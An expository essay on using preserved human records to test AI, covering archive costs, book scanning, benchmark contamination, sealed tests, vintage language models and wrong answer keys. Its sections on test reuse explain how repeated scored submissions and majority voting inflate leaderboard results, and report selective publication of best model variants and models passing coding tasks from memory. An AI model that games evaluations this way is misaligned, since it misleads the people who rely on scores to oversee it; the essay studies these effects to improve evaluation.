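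The auditors found illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, a poor initial response, and weak backup and recovery arrangements, according to Kim Su-jin (2026) in the news service Newspim. Han Jeong-ho (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea that the government now plans recovery systems for 97 important services by 2028 and will close the Daejeon centre in 2030.

For anyone keeping records to check AI, the kind of file that disappeared matters as much as the amount. A finished report often exists in several places, but the notes and drafts behind it may exist only on a shared working drive. Those notes and drafts would show whether a person reached a conclusion unaided. An evaluator who backs up the answer key but not the annotators' original labels risks losing the same kind of evidence.

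### The price of keeping data forever

Every copy costs money each year, so an archive that promises to keep a record permanently must pay for it every year without end. One way to pay is an endowment, a sum that the archive invests at the start and draws on indefinitely.

Let C be the cost of storage in the first year, d the share by which the cost falls each year, and r the yearly return on the investment after inflation. Next year's bill will be C × (1 − d), but the archive can set aside less than that today because the money will earn a return in the meantime. It needs C × (1 − d)/(1 + r). The amount for each later year is smaller by the same factor, so the total is a geometric series:

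C / (1 − (1 − d)/(1 + r))

If the archive costs 100 in its first year, its costs fall by 10% a year and its endowment earns 2% a year, it needs an endowment of 850. If costs stay at 100 a year, it needs 5,100.

| Yearly fall in cost | Return of 1% | Return of 2% | Return of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 326 | 319 | 306 |
| 10% | 918 | 850 | 743 |
| 5% | 1,683 | 1,457 | 1,156 |
| 0% | 10,100 | 5,100 | 2,600 |

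If the cost of keeping an archive falls quickly, investment returns hardly matter, because most of the spending comes in the first few years. An archive whose costs don't fall depends almost entirely on those returns, and if its costs rise as fast as its investments grow, no sum is large enough to fund it indefinitely.

A single jump in storage prices can also ruin a sound plan. Suppose the archive invests 850 and pays the first bill of 100. The remaining 750 grows to 765, exactly enough if the next bill is 90. If the price doubles instead, the bill is 200. Even if prices then go back to falling by 10% a year, the archive can make only four more full payments. Archives buy disks from the same manufacturers as the companies building AI data centres, so they can't assume prices will fall steadily.

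Forecasts of cheaper storage have been wrong before. Rosenthal describes a 2008 graph from the disk maker Seagate that showed its next generation of drives reaching the market in 2009. In 2025 the company was only starting to ship them to the largest data-centre operators.

An archive also has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, and wages don't fall by 10% a year. If half of the first year's 100 goes on staff whose cost stays level, and half on storage that gets 10% cheaper each year, the endowment has to be 2,975, not 850, so an archive that plans around the price of disks alone will promise far more than it can pay for.

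### Pages that archives can't collect

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Reich and Rosenthal expected its collection to reach a trillion pages by 2026. Researchers depend on it to find out what a page contained on a given date, and some estimates of how much AI text is on the web come from its copies.

Some publishers now block the archive's crawlers, the programs that visit and copy pages, because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive without paying. The publisher may then hold the only copy of anything new. If it later edits an article, outsiders may be unable to prove the original wording.

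Blocking can also distort estimates of how much of the web is written by AI. Suppose a sample contains 500 newspaper pages, of which AI wrote 5%, and 500 pages from other sites, of which AI wrote 45%. The overall AI share is 25%. If the newspapers that published 300 of those pages then block the crawler, the sample shrinks to 700 pages and the AI share rises to 34%, although nothing on the web has changed. A researcher who didn't know about the blocks might report this as an increase in AI text.

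Publishers have a reasonable complaint, since a free public copy can compete with the articles they sell. In a compromise modeled on CLOCKSS, news publishers could let an archive collect their pages now but keep them closed for a fixed number of years, or until the originals disappear. This would also help evaluators, because AI developers couldn't train on the closed pages by crawling the archive.

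### Research done inside AI services

Some scholarship is hard to save even when everyone gives permission. In *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) raises this concern about AI workbenches for researchers. His main example is Claude Science, a test version of an app from the AI company Anthropic. It combines language models with connections to scientific databases, written instructions for handling data, and extra computing power from a university or the cloud.

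A library can save the article produced with such a workbench, along with the data and the written instructions, which are small text files. It can't save the model if the company doesn't let anyone download it. Rerunning the work may not reproduce the result either, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Cohen found that identical searches of the academic literature returned different sets of articles. Several AI agents may also work in parallel for hours, which leaves a much messier record than a single conversation.

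Archivists can keep old software usable either by building a modern system that imitates the old machine or by converting the files to newer formats. Cohen doubts that either method will work for huge models that keep changing on a company's servers. He thinks it might be impossible to recreate a researcher's workbench even five years later.

Claude Science records how it produced each result, including the code, the software environment, a plain description of the work and the conversation with the model. Cohen suggests that universities store such records beside the published article. The records wouldn't let anyone repeat the research exactly, but they would show which parts a person did, which matters more for checking AI. Suppose a 2026 chemistry paper reports 200 melting points measured in a laboratory and sorts the compounds into groups proposed by a model. An evaluator who has the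 record can use the measurements as ground truth and ignore the groups. Otherwise, the evaluator may test one model against another model's output.

### Books bought for scanning

Printed books from before 2022 are almost free of AI text, and nobody can alter the copies on other people's shelves. AI companies want these books for training data, and some have been cutting them up.

The process became public through *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a copyright case that three authors brought in the federal district court for Northern California. According to the court, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw away the paper. In an internal document, the company called this "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". *Books Have Always Been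 Destroyed. But Never Like This* (Goldin, 2026) quotes another line: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

The court found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without the author's permission. It reasoned that each digital copy had replaced a paper copy and that no evidence showed Anthropic had shared the scans outside the company. The court found that training on the books was fair use too, because the training was highly transformative. But it refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded for its library. The company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

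TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law, argues that the ruling gives companies an incentive to destroy the books they scan. The ruling may also increase the number of copies destroyed. A company whose legal position depends on not sharing its scans can't easily pass them to another company, so each one has to buy and cut up its own copy. If fifteen copies of a title are for sale and twenty companies want it, the second-hand market could lose all fifteen. Other courts may disagree. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* cites an Oxford specialist who says that British law requires permission for such copying by default.

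Like Anthropic, Amazon buys books. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes how reporters put a tracking device in a bulk order and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there said they cut off bindings to scan books faster. Amazon said only that it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products and services. In the Wall Street Journal's *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, one bookseller said she had tracked a book from a similar order to Las Vegas and then to Mexicali, Mexico, where the map showed a paper-recycling plant.

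Other reported orders are less certain. A company called 2077AI asked a Dutch bookseller for a quote on 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, for shipment to China. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, could not confirm what the books were for. The book database ISBNdb advertised bulk supplies of books for AI training, then took the page down. 404 Media quotes a notice on ISBNdb's website saying the company had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

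Anthropic says that none of its programmes buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books. Elon Musk said he had asked SpaceX's AI team to keep rare books and scan them without cutting off the spines. The evidence from booksellers mostly fits these statements. Buyers seem to work from lists of ISBNs, which have identified editions only since about 1970, so the lists exclude most antiquarian books. One seller quoted by FlowingData said that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Much of what the orders did include was stock that nobody had wanted for fifteen or twenty years.

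But a book can be scarce without being old or expensive. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, the bookseller Scott Brown lists four books that he believes went to AI companies. They include a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in western New Guinea, with maps and word lists, and a 1981 catalogue of theses on languages of the Pacific and South-East Asia. Works like these could be very useful for testing a model on languages that have little text online. Brown also describes a colleague who worried about sending an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism to be cut up, but he points out that withholding such books strengthens the models' bias towards mainstream views.

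A sale does more harm when fewer other copies exist. Derek Walker, an Edinburgh bookseller, told the BBC that an academic book is no great loss if the publisher printed 100 copies and libraries hold 75 of them. He has also sold the only known copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and destroying a book like that would be a greater loss. Nobody outside the companies knows how many scarce titles they have destroyed. Goldin writes that no record shows which books are gone, but the court says that Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books it acquired. The company could publish that catalogue without releasing any of the books' text.

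The scans preserve the text, but they have limited use for checking AI. Outsiders can't consult them, and a developer can hardly use a book from its own training data as an unseen test. The ruling also depended partly on Anthropic keeping the scans to itself, so it doesn't clearly allow the company to give one to a library.

Companies could avoid most of the risk by checking how rare each book is before they cut it. Amazon's staff reportedly scan each book's barcode on arrival. A program could look up the barcode number in a shared library catalogue and flag any title that only a few libraries hold for slower scanning that leaves the book intact. A person would still need to check books without an ISBN and copies with an author's inscription or a reader's notes.

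## Turning records into tests

Anyone who turns human records into a test must decide who may see them. If a library puts its scan of a rare word list online, for example, any linguist can check the entries, but AI companies can train on them. Keeping the scan private keeps the words out of training data, but outsiders then have to trust the library's report of how well a model did on them.

### How a public test wears out

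SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI programming, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change a project's code to fix a reported bug, and a program then runs the project's own tests to check the change. The benchmark is completely open, so anyone can read the problems, rerun the scoring or dispute a result. But the human programmers' fixes are public too, so a model may have read them during training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI's page about it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

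Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems unaided and has memorised the solutions to a share e, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. Its score will be

a + e × (1 − a)

A model that can solve 60% of the problems and has memorised 30% of the solutions scores 72%. A model that can solve 65% but has memorised only 5% scores 67%, so someone choosing by score would pick the model that is worse at programming.

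Evaluators can keep replacing a test's questions. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, a test that takes its questions from papers that appeared after the tested models' training data ends. The questions are public, so each set stays fresh only until developers collect training data for their next models.

Secrecy avoids this problem but creates others. FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems, of which only 12 are public. OpenAI paid for the test and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained on them, or whether the hidden problems are as hard as the 12 public ones.

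### Questions from unpublished archives

Archives contain much material that has never been online. In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) tested whether AI could write catalogue records for 87 newly scanned dissertations (1,886 page images) from Oxford's Bodleian Libraries. They thought it very unlikely that the texts were already online, so a model would have to read the pages instead of recalling an existing record. They took the correct answers from the library's old card catalogue, which people had compiled.

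The team gave each of five models 12 versions of the instructions, which produced 5,220 records. A program compared each record with the card. One of its measures was word overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Identical sets of words score 1.

But the cards were also images, so the team used GPT-4.1, one of the five models under test, to transcribe them and arrange their contents in the catalogue format. Arana-Catania and Jefferies considered this an easy task because the cards were neat and already divided into fields. They also compared the models' output with 13 records that the library had recently redone more thoroughly. The table gives the average word overlap for output in MARC, a standard library format, across the four sets of instructions that specified that format.

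| Model | Overlap with the 87 cards | Overlap with the 13 full records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

GPT-4.1 ranked last against the answers it had transcribed and first against the human records, so there is no sign that the transcription favoured it. But the choice of answers changed which model ranked first. Thirteen records are too few to settle the ranking, and scores should be lower when a fuller record contains details that the models didn't supply. Agreement with the cards may also be higher partly because of layout, since a language model had formatted both texts.

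Reading the records revealed errors that did not show in the averages. For a Leiden dissertation of 1759, GPT-4.1 gave a height of 22 cm, although the team had cropped the ruler out of the scans. When asked for the same record in another format, it gave the date as 1770 and linked Leiden University to a Library of Congress entry for a person. A wrong year changes only one word, so it barely affects the overlap, but it could lead a historian to misdate the work.

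The assumption that the models hadn't seen the texts also needs checking. A printed dissertation usually exists in several copies, and another library may have scanned one, so an evaluator would have to search for each title before calling it unseen. The dates of the collection are also unclear. Arana-Catania and Jefferies describe the dissertations as mainly from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, while Bodleian Libraries dates the collection to the nineteenth and twentieth in *Bodleian Digitisation Research project*.

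OpenAI funded the project, and four of the five models are its own. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but there may not be much time to do so. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, the library plans to make the scanned collections available online, after which developers can train on them. The project has produced about 125,000 images of dissertations, enough for roughly 66 tests of the same size. The library could publish most of them now and hold back a tenth for a few years. Some readers would have to wait, but the images held back would be enough for six more tests.

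### Sealed tests

An organiser can also keep a whole test secret until it is over. The organiser first publishes a hash of the questions and answers, which commits the organiser to them without revealing them. An independent body then runs the models, and the organiser releases everything after scoring. If the questions and answers match the hash, the organiser hasn't changed an answer to help a favoured company.

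First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has tried two versions of this. In February 2026 it published ten questions from its members' research, along with encrypted answers that had never been online, and released the answers on 13 February. Anyone could examine the questions, but participants ran their own AI systems, and nobody verified how much human help those systems received.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the next round, in which the organisers kept the problems secret and ran four AI systems themselves. The mathematicians who supplied the problems agreed not to discuss them with an AI system unless it retained no data, and not to work for AI companies until after September. Another expert checked each human solution. The systems had 24 hours to write proofs without further help, and the organisers labelled them with animal names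 so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written each one. At least two referees read each proof. On 10 June the organisers released the problems, both sets of solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems almost perfectly or with small errors. The result is for systems available in May 2026 and is already out of date, but other organisers can still copy the procedure.

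Keeping the answers unpublished didn't make every problem new. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem. Several solutions borrowed the paper's wording, sometimes line by line, without citing it. Outsiders could see this only because the organisers had released the proofs.

The procedure also takes a lot of expert work for the amount it measures. Thirty experts graded answers to ten problems. If one system solved five of them, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate on problems of that kind would run from about 19% to 81%. First Proof disclosed that it has received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing all the logs lets readers check whether the money affected the results, but not whether it affected the choice of problems.

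### What each score gives away

New questions are expensive, so organisers are tempted to reuse a sealed test. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and draws the resulting grid. Its organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that they disclosed about 10,000 scores. The puzzles stayed secret, but entrants could change a program, check its score, and keep the changes that raised it.

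Reuse of a test is called adaptive when each entry can depend on earlier scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, someone who knows nothing about the subject can use k scores on a test of n yes-or-no questions to inflate a result by about √(k/n).

Suppose an attacker submits k sets of random answers. Each set gets about half the questions right, but by luck some score slightly higher and some slightly lower. The attacker reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so that all k sets now score above half, by about 0.4/√n on average. The attacker then takes a majority vote of the k sets on each question. The sets' small advantages add up in proportion to k, while their random errors grow only in proportion to √k. The final entry therefore scores above half by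 roughly

0.3 × √(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. The table shows approximate scores for this attack, including cases where k is larger. On new questions, every one of these entries would score about 50%.

| Questions in the test | After 10 scores | After 100 scores | After 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 60% |

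Submitting many entries and keeping the best does less harm. With 1,000 random entries on a 1,000-question test, the best would score about 55%, compared with 79% for the vote. Still, a 5-point gain can decide a close contest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' preferences. Some companies tested several private versions of a model there and published only the one that did best, which inflated its rating.

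Reuse has often done much less damage than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues found that the attack weakens as the number of possible answers grows. On ImageNet, a test with 50,000 photographs and 1,000 possible labels, their best attack gained about 3% from 5,000 scores. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way, the best models still did well. For ARC-AGI-1, √(k/n) is 10, which is far above any possible score and so provides no guarantee. But random guesses would almost never produce a correct grid, so the attack in the table wouldn't work there. Entrants could still have tuned their programs to those 100 puzzles by trial and error.

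One defence is to publish a score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. This reveals little when a test has one overall ranking, but language-model tests often report several abilities separately. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the defence weakens as the number of abilities grows, because many more entries can be the best at one of them.

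Allouah and Duchi tested this on four collections of language-model tasks, with an attacker that combined answers from two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's task scores whenever no earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. It won on the reused questions but not on held-back ones in 95% of trials. When it saw only new record overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 entries, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. Even so, an organiser who wants to reuse a sealed test should limit the number of entries and publish detailed results only when retiring the questions.

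Running a test can also leak it. While preparing the first round of First Proof, the organisers tried their questions on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. ARC's organisers deal with this risk by keeping separate sets of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 semi-private puzzles that they send to commercial models and another 120 reserved for the final scoring of their competition, in which entrants submit their programs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and reduces the public set to a demonstration that doesn't cover everything in the private sets.

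### Facts that nobody knows yet

A test's answers can't leak if they don't exist yet. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has used this idea since 1994 to test predictions of how proteins fold. Every two years, laboratories that have just worked out a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence but don't publish the structure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to experimental accuracy. Biologists believed the result largely because DeepMind couldn't have seen the answers.

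AlphaFold's success has made the answers slightly less independent. Researchers who use X-rays to find a structure now often start with an AlphaFold prediction and adjust it to fit the measurements. Good measurements will reveal a wrong starting point, but where they are weak, an error in the prediction could remain in the structure used as the correct answer. Assessors can look for such errors by checking the predictions against the raw X-ray data as well as the finished structure.

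Weather forecasts can be tested against new observations every day. If a model predicts on Monday that the temperature in Lagos will reach 33°C on Thursday, an evaluator can check the prediction against Thursday's reading. But many AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional computer model of the atmosphere. Where observations are sparse, the conventional model fills the gaps. If the evaluator also scores an AI forecast against reanalysis, the AI may get credit for learning the conventional model's errors. Readings from thermometers and weather balloons are a better check, especially if neither model used them.

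Both kinds of test depend on people who make measurements for other reasons and whose funding isn't secure. In 2025 the journal *Science* reported that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out. The same year, the US National Weather Service suspended or reduced balloon launches at several sites because it was short of staff. Each cancelled launch leaves forecasters with less data and evaluators with fewer measurements to check forecasts against. If a country closed most of its weather stations, evaluators would struggle to tell how well AI predicts the weather there.

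Forecasting questions extend the idea to politics and economics. An evaluator asks for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, waits, and gives the forecaster a penalty equal to the squared error. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* says that the best AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

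A question about an election six months away takes six months to score, so developers often ask models to "forecast" past events instead. Models tend to do better on events from before their training data ends. They may remember the outcomes, but they also know more about the months leading up to those events, which would help even a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) argues that evaluators can't separate these two explanations using the difference in scores alone and need some reference from outside the test. Evaluators with time to wait can avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

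### Models that have read only old books

An evaluator can also leave the test public and restrict what the model has read. A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so later inventions and events are new to it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

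Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computing, and released it so that other researchers could compare the two models. If the twin can do something that talkie can't, the difference must come mostly from their training data.

The twin did better than talkie on standard tests of knowledge, as expected. The gap shrank by roughly half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

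The wording of a test also affects scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had a modern AI model rewrite a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. The score of their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. Some of the modern model's apparent common sense was familiarity with modern writing.

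Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had read nothing about digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few functions in Python, a language from the 1990s, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best solution, talkie received a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Current AI can do far more than this, but talkie can't have remembered the answer from a programming website.

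### Bad scans and later facts

A vintage model's performance depends on how accurately its training texts were transcribed. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on human transcriptions of old texts with models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of those trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which harm a vintage model more than misspelled words do.

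Later facts also get in through misdated documents and through introductions or footnotes that editors added to old books. talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, and it learned something about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. It gave correct details for about nine of them (0.9%), but never together with the right year.

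That figure probably understates the leak, because talkie fails to retain much of its training text. By the same standard, it could give details for only 53% of the earlier events. If it could also give details for 53% of the leaked events, its training text covered about 1.7% of the later ones. The true share is probably higher, since a model is less likely to retain a fact that appears once than one that appears in hundreds of books. Luo and colleagues also used a modern AI model to choose the events and mark the answers, so the test covers only events which that model has information about.

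TypewriterLM's developers traced two of its leaks to library catalogues. The model was supposed to have no information from after 1913, but it had some about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. A catalogue's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so volumes from the 1960s could pass the filter if their journal was founded in 1890. These dates were correct for the series, but the developers needed the date of each volume.

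Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also leak modern material into it. Levine and colleagues used one modern AI model to judge talkie's answers and another to write practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, as chatbots often do. Luo and colleagues were more careful, allowing TypewriterLM's practice answers to contain only words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of common words, though a modern model still wrote the first 1,000 questions. For most tests, the safest choice is the model as it was before conversational training.

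Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model comparable to the first ChatGPT. TypewriterLM, released in June, is smaller than talkie, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of training text.

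Other researchers have trained models with a different cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mainly for financial forecasting. A model whose training data ends in 2015 can be tested on forecasting the events of 2016, because it hasn't seen them and the evaluator already knows what happened. Developers still have to keep later facts out of the examples that teach the model to converse. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a modern model to discard any of these examples that mention real people, dates or events. The largest of these yearly models has 4 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence of how well the leading AI systems would forecast.

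### What an auditor can do with the records

A benchmark scores every model on the same questions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a developer's systems. An auditor with that access and the original records could learn much more than a benchmark score shows.

For example, the auditor could draw the questions from an unpublished archive only after the developer has finished a model. The auditor could use a public lottery number to select the records, so nobody could accuse the auditor of choosing ones on which a particular company would do badly. The developer couldn't have tuned the model to those questions, and the auditor could publish them afterwards because the next audit would use others.

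The auditor could also search the training data for the test material. Suppose a model answers 74% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the search finds the source text for 200 of them. If the model got 90% of those right but only 70% of the others, the overall score, which is the only figure someone outside the company has, may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar material. But the 200 questions might also be easier, since well-known documents are more likely to be online. The auditor could check this by giving all 1,000 questions to people, or to a model that has seen none of the sources.

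When the score doesn't reveal a dangerous kind of mistake, the auditor can look at more examples. The Bodleian team noticed that models often got dates wrong, but its 87 dissertations may include only a handful with a particular style of Roman numeral. An auditor with access to the whole collection could measure the error rate properly on 300 such title pages. If the model and the catalogue card gave different years, the auditor could ask to see the dissertation.

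## When the AI and the human record disagree

When a model and a catalogue card give different dates for a dissertation, an auditor can check the title page. Most benchmarks don't allow for such a check and mark the model wrong. This caused little trouble while experts were far more accurate than models. The most serious objection to using human records as ground truth is that, as AI overtakes experts, more of these disagreements will come from expert errors, and tests built on those records may penalise correct answers.

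### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Let e be the share of answers in a key that are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with the key on exactly those questions, so it scores 1 − e. A model that is right on a share a of the questions scores about

a × (1 − e)

as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never match them.

| Wrong answers in the key | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 99% of the time | Perfect model |
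|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 98% |
| 8% | 87.4% | 91.1% | 92% |
| 16% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 84% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 69.3% | 70% |

With 8% of the answer key wrong, the gap between the first two models' scores hardly changes, but the weaker model appears to make only 1.4 times as many mistakes as the stronger one, when it really makes five times as many (5% against 1%). Errors in the key can also affect safety decisions. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 90% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 87% and would not get them.

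A score above 1 − e is a warning sign, because a model can reach it only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a test of whether a program can tell when a telephone caller has finished speaking, puts the accuracy of its labels at 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would be matching some of the labelling errors. The best model tested scores 86%, well below that limit. Repeating the key's mistakes can also reverse a ranking. When e is 8%, a model that gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats half of the key's mistakes scores 91.4%, just ahead of the model that is right 99% of the time.

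An evaluator who knows how often the marking goes wrong can correct the overall score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this with the same formula researchers use for AI-text detectors. If the marking accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones, and a model scores 66%, the share of its programs that are actually correct is (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 80%. The formula can't identify which answers the marking got wrong. It also misleads if the marking is less reliable for this model's answers than for the answers used to measure its error rates.

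### Physicists correct their own answers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to five AI agents. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. It had initially appeared to get several more wrong, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected their solutions, Astra's answers to all of those problems proved right.

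Agreement is strong evidence here because the answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so two faulty calculations would hardly ever match by chance. But some of the physicists used AI to help solve their problems, and an expert who relied on an AI similar to the model could make the same mistake as the model.

A model can score low because of faulty questions, reference answers or grading, as well as its own mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six physics benchmarks and traced 308 apparent errors to their source. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was defective. In 95 an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and in only 19 had the model made a mistake. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18.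 The grader gave no credit, although the two expressions are equal.

To save time, the physicists checked four of the six benchmarks only where OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. This can find errors in the answer key that lower the model's score, but not errors that raise it. Suppose a 1,000-question key has 80 wrong answers, and the model repeats 20 of them, is right on the other 60, and gets 40 other questions wrong. It scores 90%. After an auditor checks every disagreement and corrects the 60 errors, it scores 96%, although it is right on only 94% of the questions. To find any of the remaining 20 errors, the auditor would have to check a random sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree.

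### Why Humanity's Last Exam has so many errors

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers accepted a question for review only if the leading models of the time failed it. That rule selects for mistakes, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If each attempt had been a separate question and 3% of them (2,100) had wrong answer keys, almost all of those would have passed, and they would have made up about 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. The organisers didn't expect the reviewers to check every solution in full.

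Several groups have since audited the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a check by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers 99 of the physics questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions on the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
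|---|---|---|
| The organisers | Sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| The organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| FutureHouse, according to The Decoder | Biology and chemistry | 29% wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% wrong or physically impossible |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics | At least 43% defective |
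| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% sound, 46% revised, 28% undecided |

The figures differ partly because the auditors counted different things. Ansari and colleagues included ambiguous questions, and some of the 46% that Zhai and colleagues revised had a faulty explanation but a correct answer. The figures also depend on how many experts must dissent before an answer is rejected. In the organisers' health-related sample, the 18% rises to 25% if one is enough. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of evidence that confirmed the answer, such as a decades-old paper.

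Removing bad questions can change a score substantially. When Ansari and colleagues cut the physics questions from 202 to 116, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, even though the number it got right fell slightly, from roughly 95 to 91.

### Tests that reject working programs

The keys for programming benchmarks are usually programs too, and they have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the 500-problem benchmark, even though three experts had approved each problem in 2024.

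Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one, the original programmer had written a function called get_annotation, and the test checked for that name, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, which is evidence of memory rather than programming skill. In one task, the test required an option called edit_only, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it.

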